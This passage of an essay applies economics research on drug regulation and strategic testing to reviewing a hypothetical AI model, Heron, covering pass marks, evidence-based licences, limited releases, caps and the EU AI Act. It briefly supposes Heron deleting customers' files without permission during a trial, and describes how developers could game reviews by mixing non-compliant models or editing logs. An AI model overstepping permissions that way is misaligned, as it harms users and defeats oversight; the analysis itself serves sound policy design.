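Suppose V = 200, c1 = 2, c2 = 10 and a2 = 0.10. Reaching the second gate is then worth 0.10 × 200 − 10 = 10 to the developer of an unsafe system, so a1 can be at most 2/10 = 0.20 if the gates are to deter that developer from applying. Together, the two gates can pass at most 0.20 × 0.10 = 2% of unsafe systems. A single gate with the same total cost of 12 could pass up to 12/200 = 6% and still deter the developer.

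The difference arises because a developer that fails at the first gate doesn't pay for the second. Four out of five unsafe attempts end there, so the average attempt costs 2 + 0.20 × 10 = 4, rather than 12. The c/V rule still holds if c is what an unsafe applicant expects to spend, not the full price of the review. Here, c/V is 4/200, or 2%. Splitting a review into stages makes it cheaper to apply with an unsafe system, so the gates together have to be stricter than a single gate would be.

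The limit also depends on which gate is expensive and which is strict:

| c1 | c2 | a2 | Highest a1 that still deters | Highest combined rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 2.0% |
| 2 | 10 | 0.07 | 0.50 | 3.5% |
| 6 | 6 | 0.10 | 0.43 | 4.3% |
| 10 | 2 | 0.10 | 0.56 | 5.6% |

Putting the expensive tests first makes bluffing much less attractive. It adds little to a safe developer's costs, because a safe system will probably reach the second gate and need both sets of tests in either order. A safe developer whose system passes the first gate 80% of the time spends 11.6 on average with the expensive tests first and 10 with the cheap ones first. Companies have good practical reasons to run cheap tests first, but those reasons apply to both honest developers and bluffers.

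The rate a2 applies to unsafe systems that have already passed the first gate, and these may be unusually hard for tests to catch. If the second reviewer relies largely on the file from the first gate, a2 might be 0.50, and the first gate could then pass at most 2.2% of unsafe systems. The calculation assumes each developer gets one attempt, and repeated attempts would require stricter gates.

### Safe systems that stay away

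A developer with a safe system makes the same calculation, but with a higher chance of passing. If the system's chances of passing the two gates are p1 and p2, the developer applies when p1(p2V − c2) is greater than c1. The table gives the expected profit from applying when c1 = 2 and c2 = 10, for a valuable system and for one worth a tenth as much.

| System and its chances at the two gates | V = 200 | V = 20 |
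|---|---|---|
| Unsafe: 20%, then 10% | 0 | −2 |
| Safe: 80%, then 70% | 102 | 1.2 |
| Safe, with a stricter second gate: 80%, then 60% | 86 | −0.4 |

The stricter second gate makes almost no difference to the developer of the valuable system, but it deters the other developer, whose system is just as safe, from applying. The reviewer gains nothing from this, because the developer of an unsafe system worth 20 would already have lost money by applying.

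A leading AI company is therefore unlikely to abandon a safe frontier model because the tests are hard. A small company with a specialized model might, even if the model would do a lot of good. A reviewer could set the standard according to the system's value. With a single gate costing 12, the deterrence limit would then be 6% for the valuable system and 60% for the less valuable one. But the 60% limit accounts only for deterrence, and a less valuable system can still be dangerous.

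Hossain, Chen and Chen (2025) analyzed this trade-off more fully in *Strategic Hypothesis Testing*. In their model, quality varies continuously and the company chooses how many subjects to test, paying a fixed cost plus a cost per subject. The regulator knows the costs, the revenue and the spread of quality across companies, and wants to reduce some combination of wrongful approvals and lost good products. A good product counts as lost if it fails the test or its company never applies.

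Their main result concerns a critical p-value threshold, at which a company whose product is exactly as good as existing ones would just break even by applying. A higher threshold means an easier test. Below the critical threshold, companies with inferior products don't apply, so a stricter test would only lose more good products. The best threshold is therefore never below the critical one, but it may be above it if the regulator is willing to accept some bad products to gain more good ones.

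A regulator could easily misjudge its own test because it sees only the companies that apply. Hossain and colleagues found that loosening a strict test can raise the failure rate among applicants with good products, because the looser test attracts companies whose products are only slightly better than existing ones, and these often fail. The regulator might conclude that the test had become worse at recognizing good products, even though fewer good products were being lost overall.

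Hossain and colleagues applied the model to public data on drugs and found that the usual 5% threshold was about right for a drug with the median revenue in its category. For a cancer drug earning around $5 billion, the critical threshold was between 10% and 20%. They concluded that the current standard may discourage effective drugs that earn little, such as treatments for rare diseases.

This result depends on what counts as a cost. Their median fixed cost for a cancer drug is about $650 million, including research and development. Dividing that by $5 billion gives 13%. If only $50 million of late-stage trials counted, the result would be 1%. The 13% figure suits a company deciding whether to start developing a drug, and the 1% figure suits one that has already developed a useless drug. A developer that has finished training Heron resembles the second company.

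Hossain and colleagues also consider the objection that a looser standard would tempt companies with ineffective drugs to gamble on enormous revenue. They think this unlikely, because doctors and later monitoring would usually expose such a drug before it earned so much. Their argument applies less well to AI, because a model that helps a few users build weapons may still be excellent at everything its other customers pay for.

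### Rewards tied to the strength of the evidence

To set a gate at c/V, the reviewer must know V, which the developer has reason to understate. In *Principal-Agent Hypothesis Testing*, Bates, Jordan and colleagues (2024) designed a rule that doesn't require knowing V.

They begin with a $10 million trial that approves 5% of ineffective drugs and 80% of effective ones. If approval is worth $100 million, a company with an ineffective drug loses $5 million on average by running the trial. If approval is worth $1 billion, it gains $40 million. At that value, with 20 ineffective drugs for every effective one, 56% of approved drugs would be ineffective. The same 5% standard is therefore a good safeguard when approval is worth $100 million but a poor one when it is worth $1 billion.

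Bates and colleagues propose replacing yes-or-no approval with a licence to earn up to a certain amount, which rises with the strength of the evidence. They measure evidence with an e-value, a nonnegative score that averages at most 1 if the product is bad. One example is how many times more likely the results would be from a particular good product than from a bad one. The earnings cap equals the trial cost multiplied by the e-value. If a $10 million trial produces a result 30 times more likely from a good drug than from a bad one, the company can earn up to $300 million. Bad drugs sometimes produce strong results by luck, but a company that knows its drug is bad can expect to earn no more than the $10 million it spent.

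Their main theorem is that a contract protects the regulator in the worst case if and only if every licence on offer has this property. If the public benefit of a good product rises in proportion to its profit, the best such contract offers every licence that qualifies. A company with a good drug that can earn at most V then picks an all-or-nothing licence, which pays V if the evidence passes a threshold that a bad drug would reach with probability c/V. This is the same as Tetenov's rule, but the company applies it through its own choice of licence, so the regulator doesn't need to know V.

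An appendix by Bates and colleagues extends the licence to trials run in stages, with the same result as the two-gate calculation above. At each stage the company adds its new spending to the licence it already holds, and the new evidence multiplies the total. If the system passes, an all-or-nothing bet multiplies the stake by 5 at a gate that passes 20% of bad systems, and by 10 at a gate that passes 10%. A developer that spends 2 on the first gate and passes holds a licence of 10. It then spends 10 on the second gate, bringing the total to 20, and if it passes, the licence grows to 200, which equals V.

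Real developers may dislike risk. Bates and colleagues show that this doesn't weaken the safeguard, since a gamble that is unprofitable on average looks even worse to a cautious company. But caution will also keep some companies with good products from applying. Reviewers should therefore worry more about losing good systems when the developers are small firms that one failed review could bankrupt.

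Bates and colleagues also estimated whether a company could profit by submitting a placebo to the FDA, assuming $50 million in trial costs. For a drug that would earn $10 billion, the company would lose $44 million on average if the FDA required two successful trials. It would roughly break even if the FDA required one trial at a stricter standard, and gain $444 million if success in either of two trials were enough. The FDA is usually stricter than this last rule, but it approved the Alzheimer's drug aducanumab after one positive trial and one negative trial. The estimates leave out lawsuits, damage to the company's reputation and insurers' reluctance to pay for weak drugs, all of which discourage bluffing in the same way as a higher c. In the one-gate example, an expected penalty of 6 for every unsafe application would raise the limit from 6% to 9%.

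The FDA doesn't limit what companies earn, and a reviewer of AI systems would need unusual powers to do so. Limiting the number of users might be the nearest practical equivalent. Either limit would reduce the developer's reward for bluffing, but neither would reliably limit the harm, because one user may be enough to cause it.

### When two bad models make a good one

Singh, Rodemann and colleagues (2026), in *Incentive Aware AI Regulations*, applied this approach to AI and asked which requirements a reviewer can enforce. Their regulator sees only a model's test results, not its internal workings. A provider pays an entry fee and chooses a licence whose value depends on the results. The aim is for all providers with compliant models, and no others, to enter the market.

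They proved that this is possible if and only if the non-compliant patterns of results form a credal set, a term from imprecise probability for a closed and convex set of probability distributions. Convexity, which matters most here, means that any random mixture of two non-compliant models must also be non-compliant. Closedness is a technical condition about borderline cases.

Suppose a rule requires Heron to refuse between 40% and 60% of a set of borderline questions. One version refuses everything and another refuses nothing, so both break the rule. If the developer switches between them at random, the mixture refuses about half the questions and meets the rule. No licensing system based on this evidence can approve every honest model that refuses half the questions without also approving the mixture, because their results look the same.

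Singh and colleagues demonstrated the problem using three forbidden distributions over three outcomes. Each distribution gave a different outcome a probability of 0.30 and the other two 0.35 each. A provider that mixed all three distributions equally produced each outcome a third of the time. The provider got a licence from a regulator that compared its results with each forbidden distribution separately, but not from one that also ruled out mixtures.

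A minimum for average accuracy meets the condition, because a mixture of two models that are both below the minimum is also below it. Singh and colleagues say that worst-case performance across groups meets it too, but this seems to be wrong for a minimum score in each group. Suppose one model scores 90% on biology safety and 30% on cyber safety, another does the reverse, and the rule requires at least 50% on both. Each model fails, but an equal mixture of the two scores 60% on both and passes. Safety reviews nearly always require a system to pass several tests, so the problem could arise often. A reviewer could look for mixtures by repeating questions and checking whether the answers are consistent.

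A provider that is indifferent to risk and knows its model well chooses an all-or-nothing licence, as in the work by Bates and colleagues. Singh and colleagues assumed that providers unsure about their own models are strongly averse to losing everything (technically, that they have logarithmic utility). These providers choose a licence that grows steadily with the evidence until it reaches the market cap. The regulator can then issue licences directly by that formula, because it gives the providers what they would have chosen.

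They tested the formula on Waterbirds, a collection of images in which 95% of the waterbirds used for training appear against water. An ordinarily trained model often classifies the bird by its background. The regulator set an entry fee of 15 and a cap of 250. After 300 images used for calibration, the licence of the compliant model, which was trained to rely less on the background, grew to the cap. The ordinary model never recovered its fee. The compliant model gained nearly all its advantage on the hard images, such as waterbirds on land, so a test made up mostly of easy images would hardly have separated the two models.

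The experiment was fairly easy for the regulator because it built its definition of non-compliance from an ordinary model mixed with random guessing. A reviewer of Heron would have to describe unsafe behaviour without an example of the unsafe model. In a second experiment, on fairness between two groups, the regulator needed no such example because it measured differences in treatment directly. It let providers bet on the results. Providers with a gap of 0.4 between the groups entered, and those at the limit of 0.6 stayed out.

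### A standard that moves as testing goes on

The discussion so far has assumed a fixed pass mark. But a developer that gets poor early results may stop testing, and a reviewer that wants to learn more might then do better to lower the mark. *Experimentation and Approval Mechanisms* (McClellan, 2022) studies when lowering it makes sense. In its model, a company runs a long trial at its own expense and can stop at any time. The evidence tends to rise over time if the product is good and fall if it is bad, and both sides see all of it. The company always wants approval sooner than the regulator does, and the regulator cannot pay it to continue.

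If the regulator ran the trial itself, it would use a fixed approval mark and a fixed rejection mark. When a company runs the trial, McClellan found that the approval mark should stay fixed until the evidence becomes so poor that the company is about to give up, then fall just enough to keep the company testing. The mark stays at the new level if the evidence improves, and falls again only if the evidence reaches a new low. At a certain point the regulator stops making concessions and rejects the product.

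Suppose approval needs a score of 10 and the company would give up at −6. If the regulator lets the company begin a second trial that also requires a gain of 10, the regulator is in effect approving at a total score of 4. McClellan sees this in real drug regulation, where companies often win approval with another trial after one has failed. In 2018 the FDA also proposed easier criteria for Alzheimer's drugs after many failures had discouraged investment. The drawback of a falling standard is that products approved after long testing are more likely to be bad than those approved quickly.

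The argument for lowering the mark is weak for frontier models. The developer of a system worth 200 will rarely abandon tests that cost 12, so the reviewer has little need to persuade it to continue. The argument is stronger for the system worth 20. In both cases, the argument requires the reviewer to see every result, because a developer that can hide its failures doesn't need a lower mark.

McClellan's other main result concerns a company that knows something about its product before testing begins. The regulator would like to give confident companies a lower mark, but then every company would claim to be confident. The solution can be a fast track with a penalty for failure. A company that claims confidence starts with a low approval mark. If its evidence falls below a certain level, it leaves the fast track and faces a much higher mark, which comes down gradually if results get worse.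 A company that exaggerated its confidence expects to fall off the fast track more often than an honest one, so the penalty deters it more. The FDA's expedited programmes, which date from 1988 and 1992, similarly offer easier standards at first, with possible removal after poor results.

Heron's developer might claim that its safeguards are unusually strong and ask for a shorter review. Under a fast track, the reviewer could agree on the condition that any serious failure moves Heron to a review longer and stricter than the ordinary one. Returning Heron to the ordinary review would be a weaker deterrent, since the developer would lose little by trying.

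In McClellan's model, higher testing costs always hurt the regulator when the company has no private information, because they make the company more likely to stop testing. When the company does have private information, higher costs can help the regulator, since weak applicants are less willing to pay them. The same effect raises the limit in the c/V rule, and it is a reason for developers to pay for their own tests.

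### Letting the developer choose its test

A fast track works only if the reviewer keeps its promises about the pass mark. *Delegating Experiments* (Wittbrodt and Yoder, 2025) studies a reviewer that cannot commit to a pass mark and approves whenever the evidence makes approval seem worthwhile. The reviewer can decide only which tests are acceptable. The developer has a private but imperfect idea of how good its product is, pays for any test it runs and may choose not to run one.

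They found that the reviewer always does better by offering a menu of tests, designed so that developers with different beliefs choose different ones, than by offering a single test that several kinds of developer would take. The reviewer can then infer what a developer believes from the test it chooses.

Suppose the reviewer approves a system only if it is at least 90% sure that the system is safe, and approval is worth 100 to the developer. A thorough test costs 30 and passes 95% of safe systems and 2% of unsafe ones. A modest test costs 7 and passes 55% of safe systems and 6% of unsafe ones. (These numbers are illustrative and don't come from the paper.) A developer that is 80% sure its system is safe expects a profit of 46.4 from the thorough test and 38.2 from the modest one. A developer that is 50% sure expects 18.5 from the thorough test and 23.5 from the modest one. The more confident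 developer therefore picks the thorough test and the other picks the modest one, without either having to state its belief. If the less confident developer's system passes the modest test, the reviewer can be just over 90% sure that it is safe, which is enough for approval.

The modest test rejects 45% of safe systems, and this kind of loss is typical. Wittbrodt and Yoder found that the most confident developer takes an efficient test, but every other developer that takes a test faces one that rejects too many good products. The reviewer may also find it best to exclude the least confident developers. A menu is also limited for safety review because it reveals only what developers believe about their systems. A confident developer may be wrong, though in this example it would still face the more thorough test.

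### Whether an AI reviewer can keep to its rule

Except for the menu of tests, these approaches generally rely on commitment, as an amnesty for late admissions does.

| Approach | What the reviewer must keep to | Why it might give way |
|---|---|---|
| c/V rule, with one gate or two | A published pass mark | The applicants that fail may look safe |
| Licences tied to evidence | A limit on earnings | Customers want more of a product that seems to work |
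| Falling standard | Lower marks promised after poor results | New evidence may make waiting seem wiser |
| Fast track | A stricter standard after failure | The developer asks for another chance |
| Menu of tests | Only the list of acceptable tests | The developer offers other favourable evidence |

If the c/V rule works perfectly, developers that know their systems are unsafe will not apply. The reviewer could then infer that any system that fails must be safe, since its developer would not otherwise have applied, and approve it anyway. But developers that expected this would start submitting unsafe systems. To deter them, the reviewer has to refuse some systems it believes are safe.

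McClellan showed that when the company has no private information, the falling standard's outcome can arise even if the regulator does not commit to the standard in advance. When the company has private information, as in the fast track, the full scheme requires commitment. McClellan thinks the FDA can make that commitment credible because it reviews so many drugs. If it broke its word on one, companies would stop trusting it on the next.

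A reviewer of frontier AI models decides on only a few a year, each worth billions, so a single case can easily matter more to the reviewer than its reputation. Because the same few developers return with new models, the reviewer has some reason to be consistent. But it would still face strong pressure to approve a model that narrowly failed, especially if a competitor's model had just passed.

An agency can commit to its pass marks fairly well if they are fixed by law, although legislators can change the law. A safety committee inside a company is least able to commit, because it answers to executives who gain from approval. Every result here that depends on a pass mark assumes that developers know in advance what standard they have to meet, which they cannot while the US framework remains unpublished.

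The menu of tests is the most realistic of these approaches for a reviewer that cannot commit to refusal. The reviewer can decide which tests it will accept before anyone sees the results, and publishing the list makes later exceptions easier to notice. When a developer fails a listed test, the reviewer still has to resist considering a favourable result from a test the developer chose for itself.

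## Approving a limited release first and deciding the rest from its results

Tests before release can't show everything a system will do when people use it. A reviewer can approve it for a few thousand users first, then use the results to decide whether to approve it for everyone else. The developer earns some revenue sooner than it would after a refusal, and a failure harms fewer people than it would after a general release.

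In *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026) studied when a regulator should require a limited release first and why taxes can't achieve the same result. In their model, the developer sincerely expects less harm than the regulator does, and the regulator can't observe the developer's beliefs.

### How large the release should be

The model has two periods. In the first, the developer sells the system to some number of users, and in the second it can sell to everybody or withdraw. Each user benefits but also adds to a harm that falls on the whole population, such as fraud or false information. Nobody knows how large that harm is. The developer bears either none of that harm or as much as one ordinary household does.

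Use in the first period may reveal how harmful the system is. The chance of learning this rises with the number of users, quickly at first and then more slowly, until it reaches certainty at K users. With m users, where m is below K, the chance is (m/K)<sup>r</sup>, and r lies between 0 and 1. (The paper calls this exponent alpha, a letter that statisticians use for error rates.)

The best size also depends on a benefit-cost ratio, B. The benefit is what society expects to gain, per potential user, from being able to release the system later only if the results are good. The cost is the net harm it expects from one more user now. With N potential users, the best number for the first period is

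**m = K × (r × B × N/K)<sup>1/(1 − r)</sup>**

or K, if the formula gives more than K.

Suppose there are 1,000,000 potential users, certain information requires releasing to 10,000 of them, and r is 0.5, making the outer exponent 2. If B is 0.010 for society, the bracketed term is 0.5 × 0.010 × 100 = 0.5. Its square is 0.25, so the best release for society is to 2,500 users. If B is 0.016 for the developer, the bracketed term is 0.8, and the developer wants to release to 6,400 users. The developer's ratio is higher because the developer ignores most of the harm to other people and is optimistic about the harm it does count.

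A larger trial is more likely to yield information, but it exposes society to more possible harm. Measured in units of the net harm society expects from one user, information that is certain is worth 0.010 × 1,000,000 = 10,000 units.

| Users | Chance of learning | Expected benefit | Expected cost | Net gain to society |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,500 | 50% | 5,000 | 2,500 | 2,500 |
| 6,400 | 80% | 8,000 | 6,400 | 1,600 |
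| 10,000 | 100% | 10,000 | 10,000 | 0 |

In this example, the regulator therefore learns nothing from the best trial half the time. When that happens, the system remains too risky for general release, and the developer has to withdraw it. A real reviewer could order another trial, but the model ends after two periods.

Even a successful trial leaves some uncertainty, which raises the expected harm of release. In the model, harm grows with the square of how far the system departs from what people want. If the best estimate of that departure is 1 but the remaining variance is 8, the expected harm is 1² + 8 = 9. The regulator may therefore withdraw a system that looks only slightly flawed.

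The regulator doesn't run a trial for every system. If the expected harm is small enough, it allows general release at once. In the model, the regulator also has no reason to experiment if a release can't be reversed, so it either permits or forbids the system. A developer can reverse a release of Heron over the internet by cutting off customers, but it can't take back a system whose files it has published.

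### Why taxes fail

Economists usually propose taxing harm to third parties. A regulator could charge the developer for all of the harm once it occurs. This would work perfectly if the developer and the regulator held the same beliefs, because the developer would then weigh the harm just as society does.

An optimist expects to pay very little. Suppose general release of Heron would bring in $3 billion, which is also the whole benefit to society, and the regulator sees a 10% chance that Heron will cause $50 billion of harm. The expected harm is $5 billion, so Heron should stay off the market. A developer that puts the chance at 2% expects a tax bill of $1 billion and goes ahead. If it is certain that Heron is harmless, no tax rate will stop it. (Whether it could pay $50 billion is another matter.)

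The regulator could instead charge the developer in advance for the harm the regulator expects. The developer then can't discount the present harm, but it still overrates the chance that the trial will lead to a profitable general release. Suppose the developer's ratio is still 0.016 even with this tax. It counts the same cost per user as society does, but it values certain information at 16,000 units instead of 10,000. To reduce the trial from 6,400 users to 2,500, the regulator has to add a surcharge equal to the extra 6,000 units multiplied by the chance of learning. At 2,500 users, the surcharge is 3,000 units.

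A developer as cautious as the regulator would owe no surcharge. Since only Heron's developer knows what it believes, it will claim to be cautious, avoid the surcharge and release Heron to 6,400 users. The regulator could instead charge every developer the same rate per user, but that rate would be right only on average. Guerreiro and colleagues note that a tax could work if it confiscated all the revenue of any developer that chose the wrong number of users, though such a tax is effectively a cap.

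### A cap, followed by a decision

With a cap, the regulator uses its own beliefs to calculate a limit of 2,500 users and forbids any larger release. Every developer in the model is at least as optimistic as the regulator, so each releases to exactly 2,500 users, and the regulator never has to find out what they believe. When the results arrive, it either lifts the cap or orders withdrawal.

The regulator also doesn't have to bind itself in advance. The model's result holds when the regulator does what seems best in each period given the evidence so far. This is an advantage over most of the approval rules in the previous section, which require a reviewer to refuse systems that it would by then prefer to approve. Withdrawal at this point is probably also easier in practice, because it disappoints 2,500 customers rather than a million.

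Guerreiro and colleagues judge the outcome by the regulator's beliefs, so they don't account for the possibility that the regulator is wrong. If the developer's ratio of 0.016 were correct, the cap of 2,500 would be too low. The formula also assumes that harm rises in proportion to the number of users. That assumption fits fraud better than weapons, because a single user may be enough to cause the harm from weapons, so who gets access matters more than how many people do.

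### If the developer keeps the records

In the model, everyone sees the results of the limited release. Guerreiro and colleagues say that they do not study how to extract hidden information from developers, and that the developers in their model honestly disagree with the regulator. Their policy therefore corrects for developers' optimism. But a developer that wanted to mislead the reviewer would have opportunities to do so during a limited release, because it normally holds the usage logs, picks the users and decides what counts as an incident.

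The developer would gain nothing by withholding the logs altogether, because a trial without information ends in withdrawal. It could gain more by editing them. Suppose the reviewer starts out 60% sure that Heron is safe and needs to be 90% sure to approve general release. During the trial, an unsafe Heron would cause a serious incident nine times in ten, and a safe one never would. If unedited logs show no serious incident, the reviewer can be about 94% sure that Heron is safe, and approves general release.

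Suppose a developer with incidents removes them from the record half the time. An unsafe Heron then produces a clean record 55% of the time instead of 10%, and a clean record should leave the reviewer only 73% sure that the system is safe. A reviewer who trusts clean records will approve most unsafe systems, while one who doesn't will refuse everyone, including honest developers who had no incidents.

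The choice of users can make a trial useless even if the developer reports the results accurately. Suppose one user in 500 works with Heron in a way that sets off its dangerous behaviour, perhaps by leaving it to run unattended for days. A random group of 2,500 would include about five such people, and the chance of including none is below 1%. If the developer instead fills the trial with customers among whom only one in 25,000 works that way, there is a 90% chance that the trial won't reveal the behaviour.

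This also changes the release-size calculation. Suppose that, with hand-picked users, a trial needs 40,000 people instead of 10,000 to be certain of teaching something. A trial of 2,500 then has a 25% chance of doing so, which is worth 2,500 units. It also costs 2,500, so society gains nothing overall. Under the formula, the best trial size is now only 625 users, with a one-in-eight chance of learning something. Trusted customers probably do less harm, which is a good reason to start with them, but a trial without incidents among them is weak evidence of what strangers will do.

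Definitions are the easiest to abuse. Heron might delete customers' files without permission 40 times during the trial. If the developer defines an incident as a deletion that nobody could reverse, it might truthfully report only three.

To restore the model's result, the reviewer would need these arrangements before the trial starts:

- The logs go to the reviewer, or to someone independent of the developer, as people use the system, so that any later deletion shows.
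- The reviewer draws part of the user group at random from the applicants, and sets quotas for the kinds of use that worry it most.
- The trial plan defines an incident, and the reviewer rereads a random sample of the sessions that the developer marked harmless.
- Users can report problems directly to the reviewer.

The rereading need not be a large job. If 1% of the sessions marked harmless were really incidents, a random sample of 300 would have a 95% chance of including at least one. Confidentiality is a more serious obstacle, because business customers put private material into these systems. This is easier to solve in a limited release than in a general one, since the developer can make consent to inspection a condition of joining. Even full access won't reveal harm that the logs don't record, such as a user following Heron's bad advice a month later.

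### Limits that move with the evidence

Koh and Sanguanmoo (2024), in *Robust Technology Regulation*, studied a regulator and a firm that both learn about a technology as it spreads. The firm sees everything the regulator sees and possibly more, and the regulator does not know how much more. The spread is irreversible, and the firm is more willing to take risks than the regulator.

The recommended policy is a limit that loosens as the regulator becomes more optimistic and tightens as it becomes less optimistic. The regulator sets the limit at the point where it would stop if it ran the project itself using only its own information. Below the limit, the firm may expand or stop as it likes, with no tax or subsidy for either choice.

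Under this rule, the firm's private knowledge can't hurt the regulator. If the firm stops before the limit, it does so because of something it knows. The regulator is more cautious, so it would also have stopped if it had known the same thing. If the firm goes to the limit, the regulator is no worse off than if it had run the project alone. No other rule guarantees the regulator a better outcome in the worst case. The regulator also doesn't need to commit to the rule in advance, because it never has a reason to abandon it along the way.

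Without a hard limit, the danger comes from what Koh and Sanguanmoo call weak optimism. Suppose Heron's developer needs to be 70% sure of its safety before adding users, and the reviewer would want 90%. Each month without an accident makes the developer a little more confident, perhaps from 70% to 75%, then 80%. It keeps expanding, although a reviewer with the same information would have stopped it at the start. When disasters are rare, their absence is weak evidence of safety, but it accumulates about fast enough for such a developer to keep expanding. In the model, the resulting losses can be worse than if the developer had learned nothing.

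They also warn against rewarding participants for expanding, because a firm that earns a subsidy for growth has less reason to stop when it discovers a problem. They cite a legal review by Allen (2025), who found that financial regulators had come to promote the products they had picked for special testing schemes, and that harmful products such as predatory loans spread as a result.

All this requires the regulator to have some information of its own. In the model, the firm may know more than the regulator but can't tamper with what the regulator sees. A reviewer that sees only what the developer sends is closer to a special case in the same paper, in which the regulator learns nothing and the best limit never changes. On that reasoning, a reviewer without its own access to the logs should not raise Heron's cap from 2,500 to 20,000 just because the developer reports a quiet month.

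Some side effects appear only after enough time has passed, however many people use the product. A later paper by Koh and Sanguanmoo, *Technology Speed Limits* (2026), therefore adds learning by waiting. The best rule is then a speed limit that caps how far the firm can scale up in each period and changes as evidence arrives. A firm that scales up more slowly than the limit allows can still stop at a small scale if bad news comes later. The same rule works if waiting also gives society time to prepare defences. For Heron, this suggests setting a minimum length for the limited release as well as a maximum number of users.

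### Approving early and withdrawing later

A regulator that can withdraw a product might approve it sooner and learn the rest once it is on the market. *Regulation with Experimentation* (Henry, Loseto and Ottaviani, 2018) compares three ways of controlling a firm that would otherwise release its product immediately and never withdraw it. The regulator can require approval before release, order withdrawal after enough bad news, or make the firm pay for harm while the product is on the market.

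Withdrawal and liability affect testing differently even if they remove the product at the same point. A firm facing only withdrawal keeps everything it earned before the order, so it has more to gain from a successful product and is more willing to pay for tests. If tests are cheap enough, it also releases later, because a product that starts with stronger evidence is further from the point of withdrawal. Liability takes away some of those earnings, which gives the firm less reason to test.

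The best combination of approval, withdrawal and liability rules depends on how much a good product benefits people other than the firm. If those benefits are small, the regulator should set approval and withdrawal standards at their ideal levels and add liability, so that firms don't spend too much on testing doubtful products. If they are large, firms test too little, so the regulator should drop liability, approve products more easily and tolerate more bad news before withdrawing them. Henry and colleagues think this roughly fits practice, since liability is important for ordinary products and aircraft but rare for drugs.

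I don't think this result applies to the worst risks from AI, though a developer could cite it in favour of early approval because AI's benefits may be very large. In the model, harm builds up only while the product is on the market, so withdrawal stops it. If Heron helps somebody make a pathogen in its first week, withdrawing it in the second achieves little. Aviation also gives reason to doubt easy approval backed by liability. Henry and colleagues contrast the twelve years a drug takes on average from pre-clinical testing to approval with the less than two years of tests on the Boeing 737 MAX, whose maker concealed what it knew.

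All news is public in this model too, and that assumption matters even more after release than before it. The US Supreme Court faced the issue of disclosure in 2009, when it ruled six to three that FDA approval does not protect a drug company from lawsuits under state law. Supporters of the lawsuits argued that the threat of being sued makes companies disclose harm sooner and withdraw dangerous drugs voluntarily. The model can't be used to test this argument because it assumes that everyone sees bad news at once.

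### Conditional approval

Drug regulators already combine a limited release with a later decision. The FDA's accelerated approval, which grew out of protests by AIDS activists in 1988, lets a company sell a drug after fairly small trials while it runs the large ones. The agency granted seven such approvals in 2024, six of them for rare diseases.

Xu, Lopomo and colleagues (2025), in *Conditional and Lenient Drug Approvals*, asked how generous such approvals should be when only the company knows what the large trial will cost. The regulator can make the trial worthwhile for the company by letting it sell to some or all patients in the meantime, or by promising an easier standard for final approval. They found that the best policy is a single take-it-or-leave-it offer.

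Suppose selling to all patients during the trial would earn 1, and selling after final approval would earn 2, plus up to 1 more if doctors already know the drug. The trial costs 0.6 and has a 20% chance of leading to final approval. With no early sales, the company expects 0.4 from the trial and won't run it. If the regulator allows sales to one patient in six, the company earns 0.17 during the trial and expects 0.43 afterwards, which just covers the cost. Anything beyond that exposes more patients to an unproven drug without making the trial any more likely. (The numbers are illustrative.)

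Xu and colleagues find that if the company's costs are low enough, the regulator should offer no inducement. It should allow early sales only when the evidence so far suggests the drug is worth having, and it should leave the standard for final approval unchanged. This finding applies to Heron, because its tests cost little compared with the value of approval. McClellan's falling pass mark suits Heron badly for the same reason. Heron's reviewer may have good reasons to allow a limited release, but the developer doesn't need that inducement to finish its tests.

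A company already earning money from early sales has less reason to hurry towards a result that might end them. Orlov and co-authors (2020), cited by Xu and colleagues, show that firms may delay reporting bad news to postpone withdrawal. The FDA now makes companies begin the large trial before it grants conditional approval. Final approvals can also rest on weak evidence. Of 46 cancer uses that won final approval after a conditional one, nine had no statistically significant evidence of benefit in the medical literature.

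A reviewer of Heron could remove much of the developer's incentive to delay its results by giving the limited release an end date. The developer makes money from a delay if access continues until the reviewer objects, but loses money if access stops automatically unless the reviewer extends it.

### Testing under the EU AI Act

Regulators often call a supervised trial of a new product a regulatory sandbox. Britain's financial regulator introduced the idea in 2015, and more than 50 regulators have since adopted it. Evidence on whether sandboxes make products safer is harder to find. Koh and Sanguanmoo cite an estimate that British financial firms raised 15% more capital because of the sandbox, but this doesn't measure harm to their customers.

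The EU's AI Act has two schemes for testing a system before it goes on the market. Genicot and Guimaraes Moraes (2025), in *Exploring the boundaries of AI regulatory sandboxes under the AI Act*, found the relation between them confusing and in places inconsistent. The Act calls the developer the provider.

| | Sandbox (Article 57) | Real-world test outside a sandbox (Article 60) |
|---|---|---|
| Who starts it | A national authority sets it up and agrees a plan with the provider | The provider submits a plan, which the authority must approve |
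| Time limit | Limited, but with no fixed maximum | Six months, which the provider can extend by another six |
| Supervision | Guidance during the test, with power to suspend or end it | Unannounced inspections, on site or remote |
| Record | The authority writes an exit report on activities and results | No exit report, but the provider must report serious incidents |

Article 60 covers systems that the Act classes as high-risk. Genicot and Guimaraes Moraes prefer a reading in which a high-risk system tested on real users inside a sandbox has to follow both the sandbox rules and Article 60.

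Some features of the sandbox encourage honesty. The authority writes the exit report, so the provider can't decide alone what goes into it. The authority also can't fine a provider that keeps to the plan and follows its guidance in good faith, which makes admitting a problem during the test less risky than it would be elsewhere. This rule protects providers less than it seems to, because most of the Act's duties don't apply until a system is on the market, and the provider remains liable for any damage to third parties.

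Outsiders may see very little of the results of a limited release. Under the Act as adopted in 2024, the public can read an exit report only if the provider and the authority both agree to publish it, though authorities must publish at least summaries of their annual reports. Tests under Article 60 don't produce an exit report. An authority that has the logs can make a good decision using private data, but other developers and outside researchers can't check that decision.

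The EU has a limited trial but usually lacks the decision that is supposed to follow it. For most high-risk systems, the provider assesses its own compliance and needs nobody's permission to sell. A good exit report from the trial can speed up that assessment, but a bad one doesn't automatically lead to refusal. Guerreiro and colleagues write that Europe's approach closely mirrors the policy in their model, which seems too generous.

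### The restricted release of Claude Mythos

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Project Glasswing, a restricted release of its Claude Mythos model. Guerreiro and colleagues recall that when they first presented their paper, people often found it implausible that a company would hold back a product to learn about its risks to society. They describe Glasswing as a release of this kind, designed to produce information before wider deployment.

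Anthropic's release matches only part of the policy in the model, where a regulator, not the developer, sets the cap and makes the second decision. Without a regulator, a developer in the model chooses the equivalent of 6,400 users, and it limits the release only if it expects to bear some of the harm. Anthropic may have kept its launch small to protect its reputation or for other reasons.

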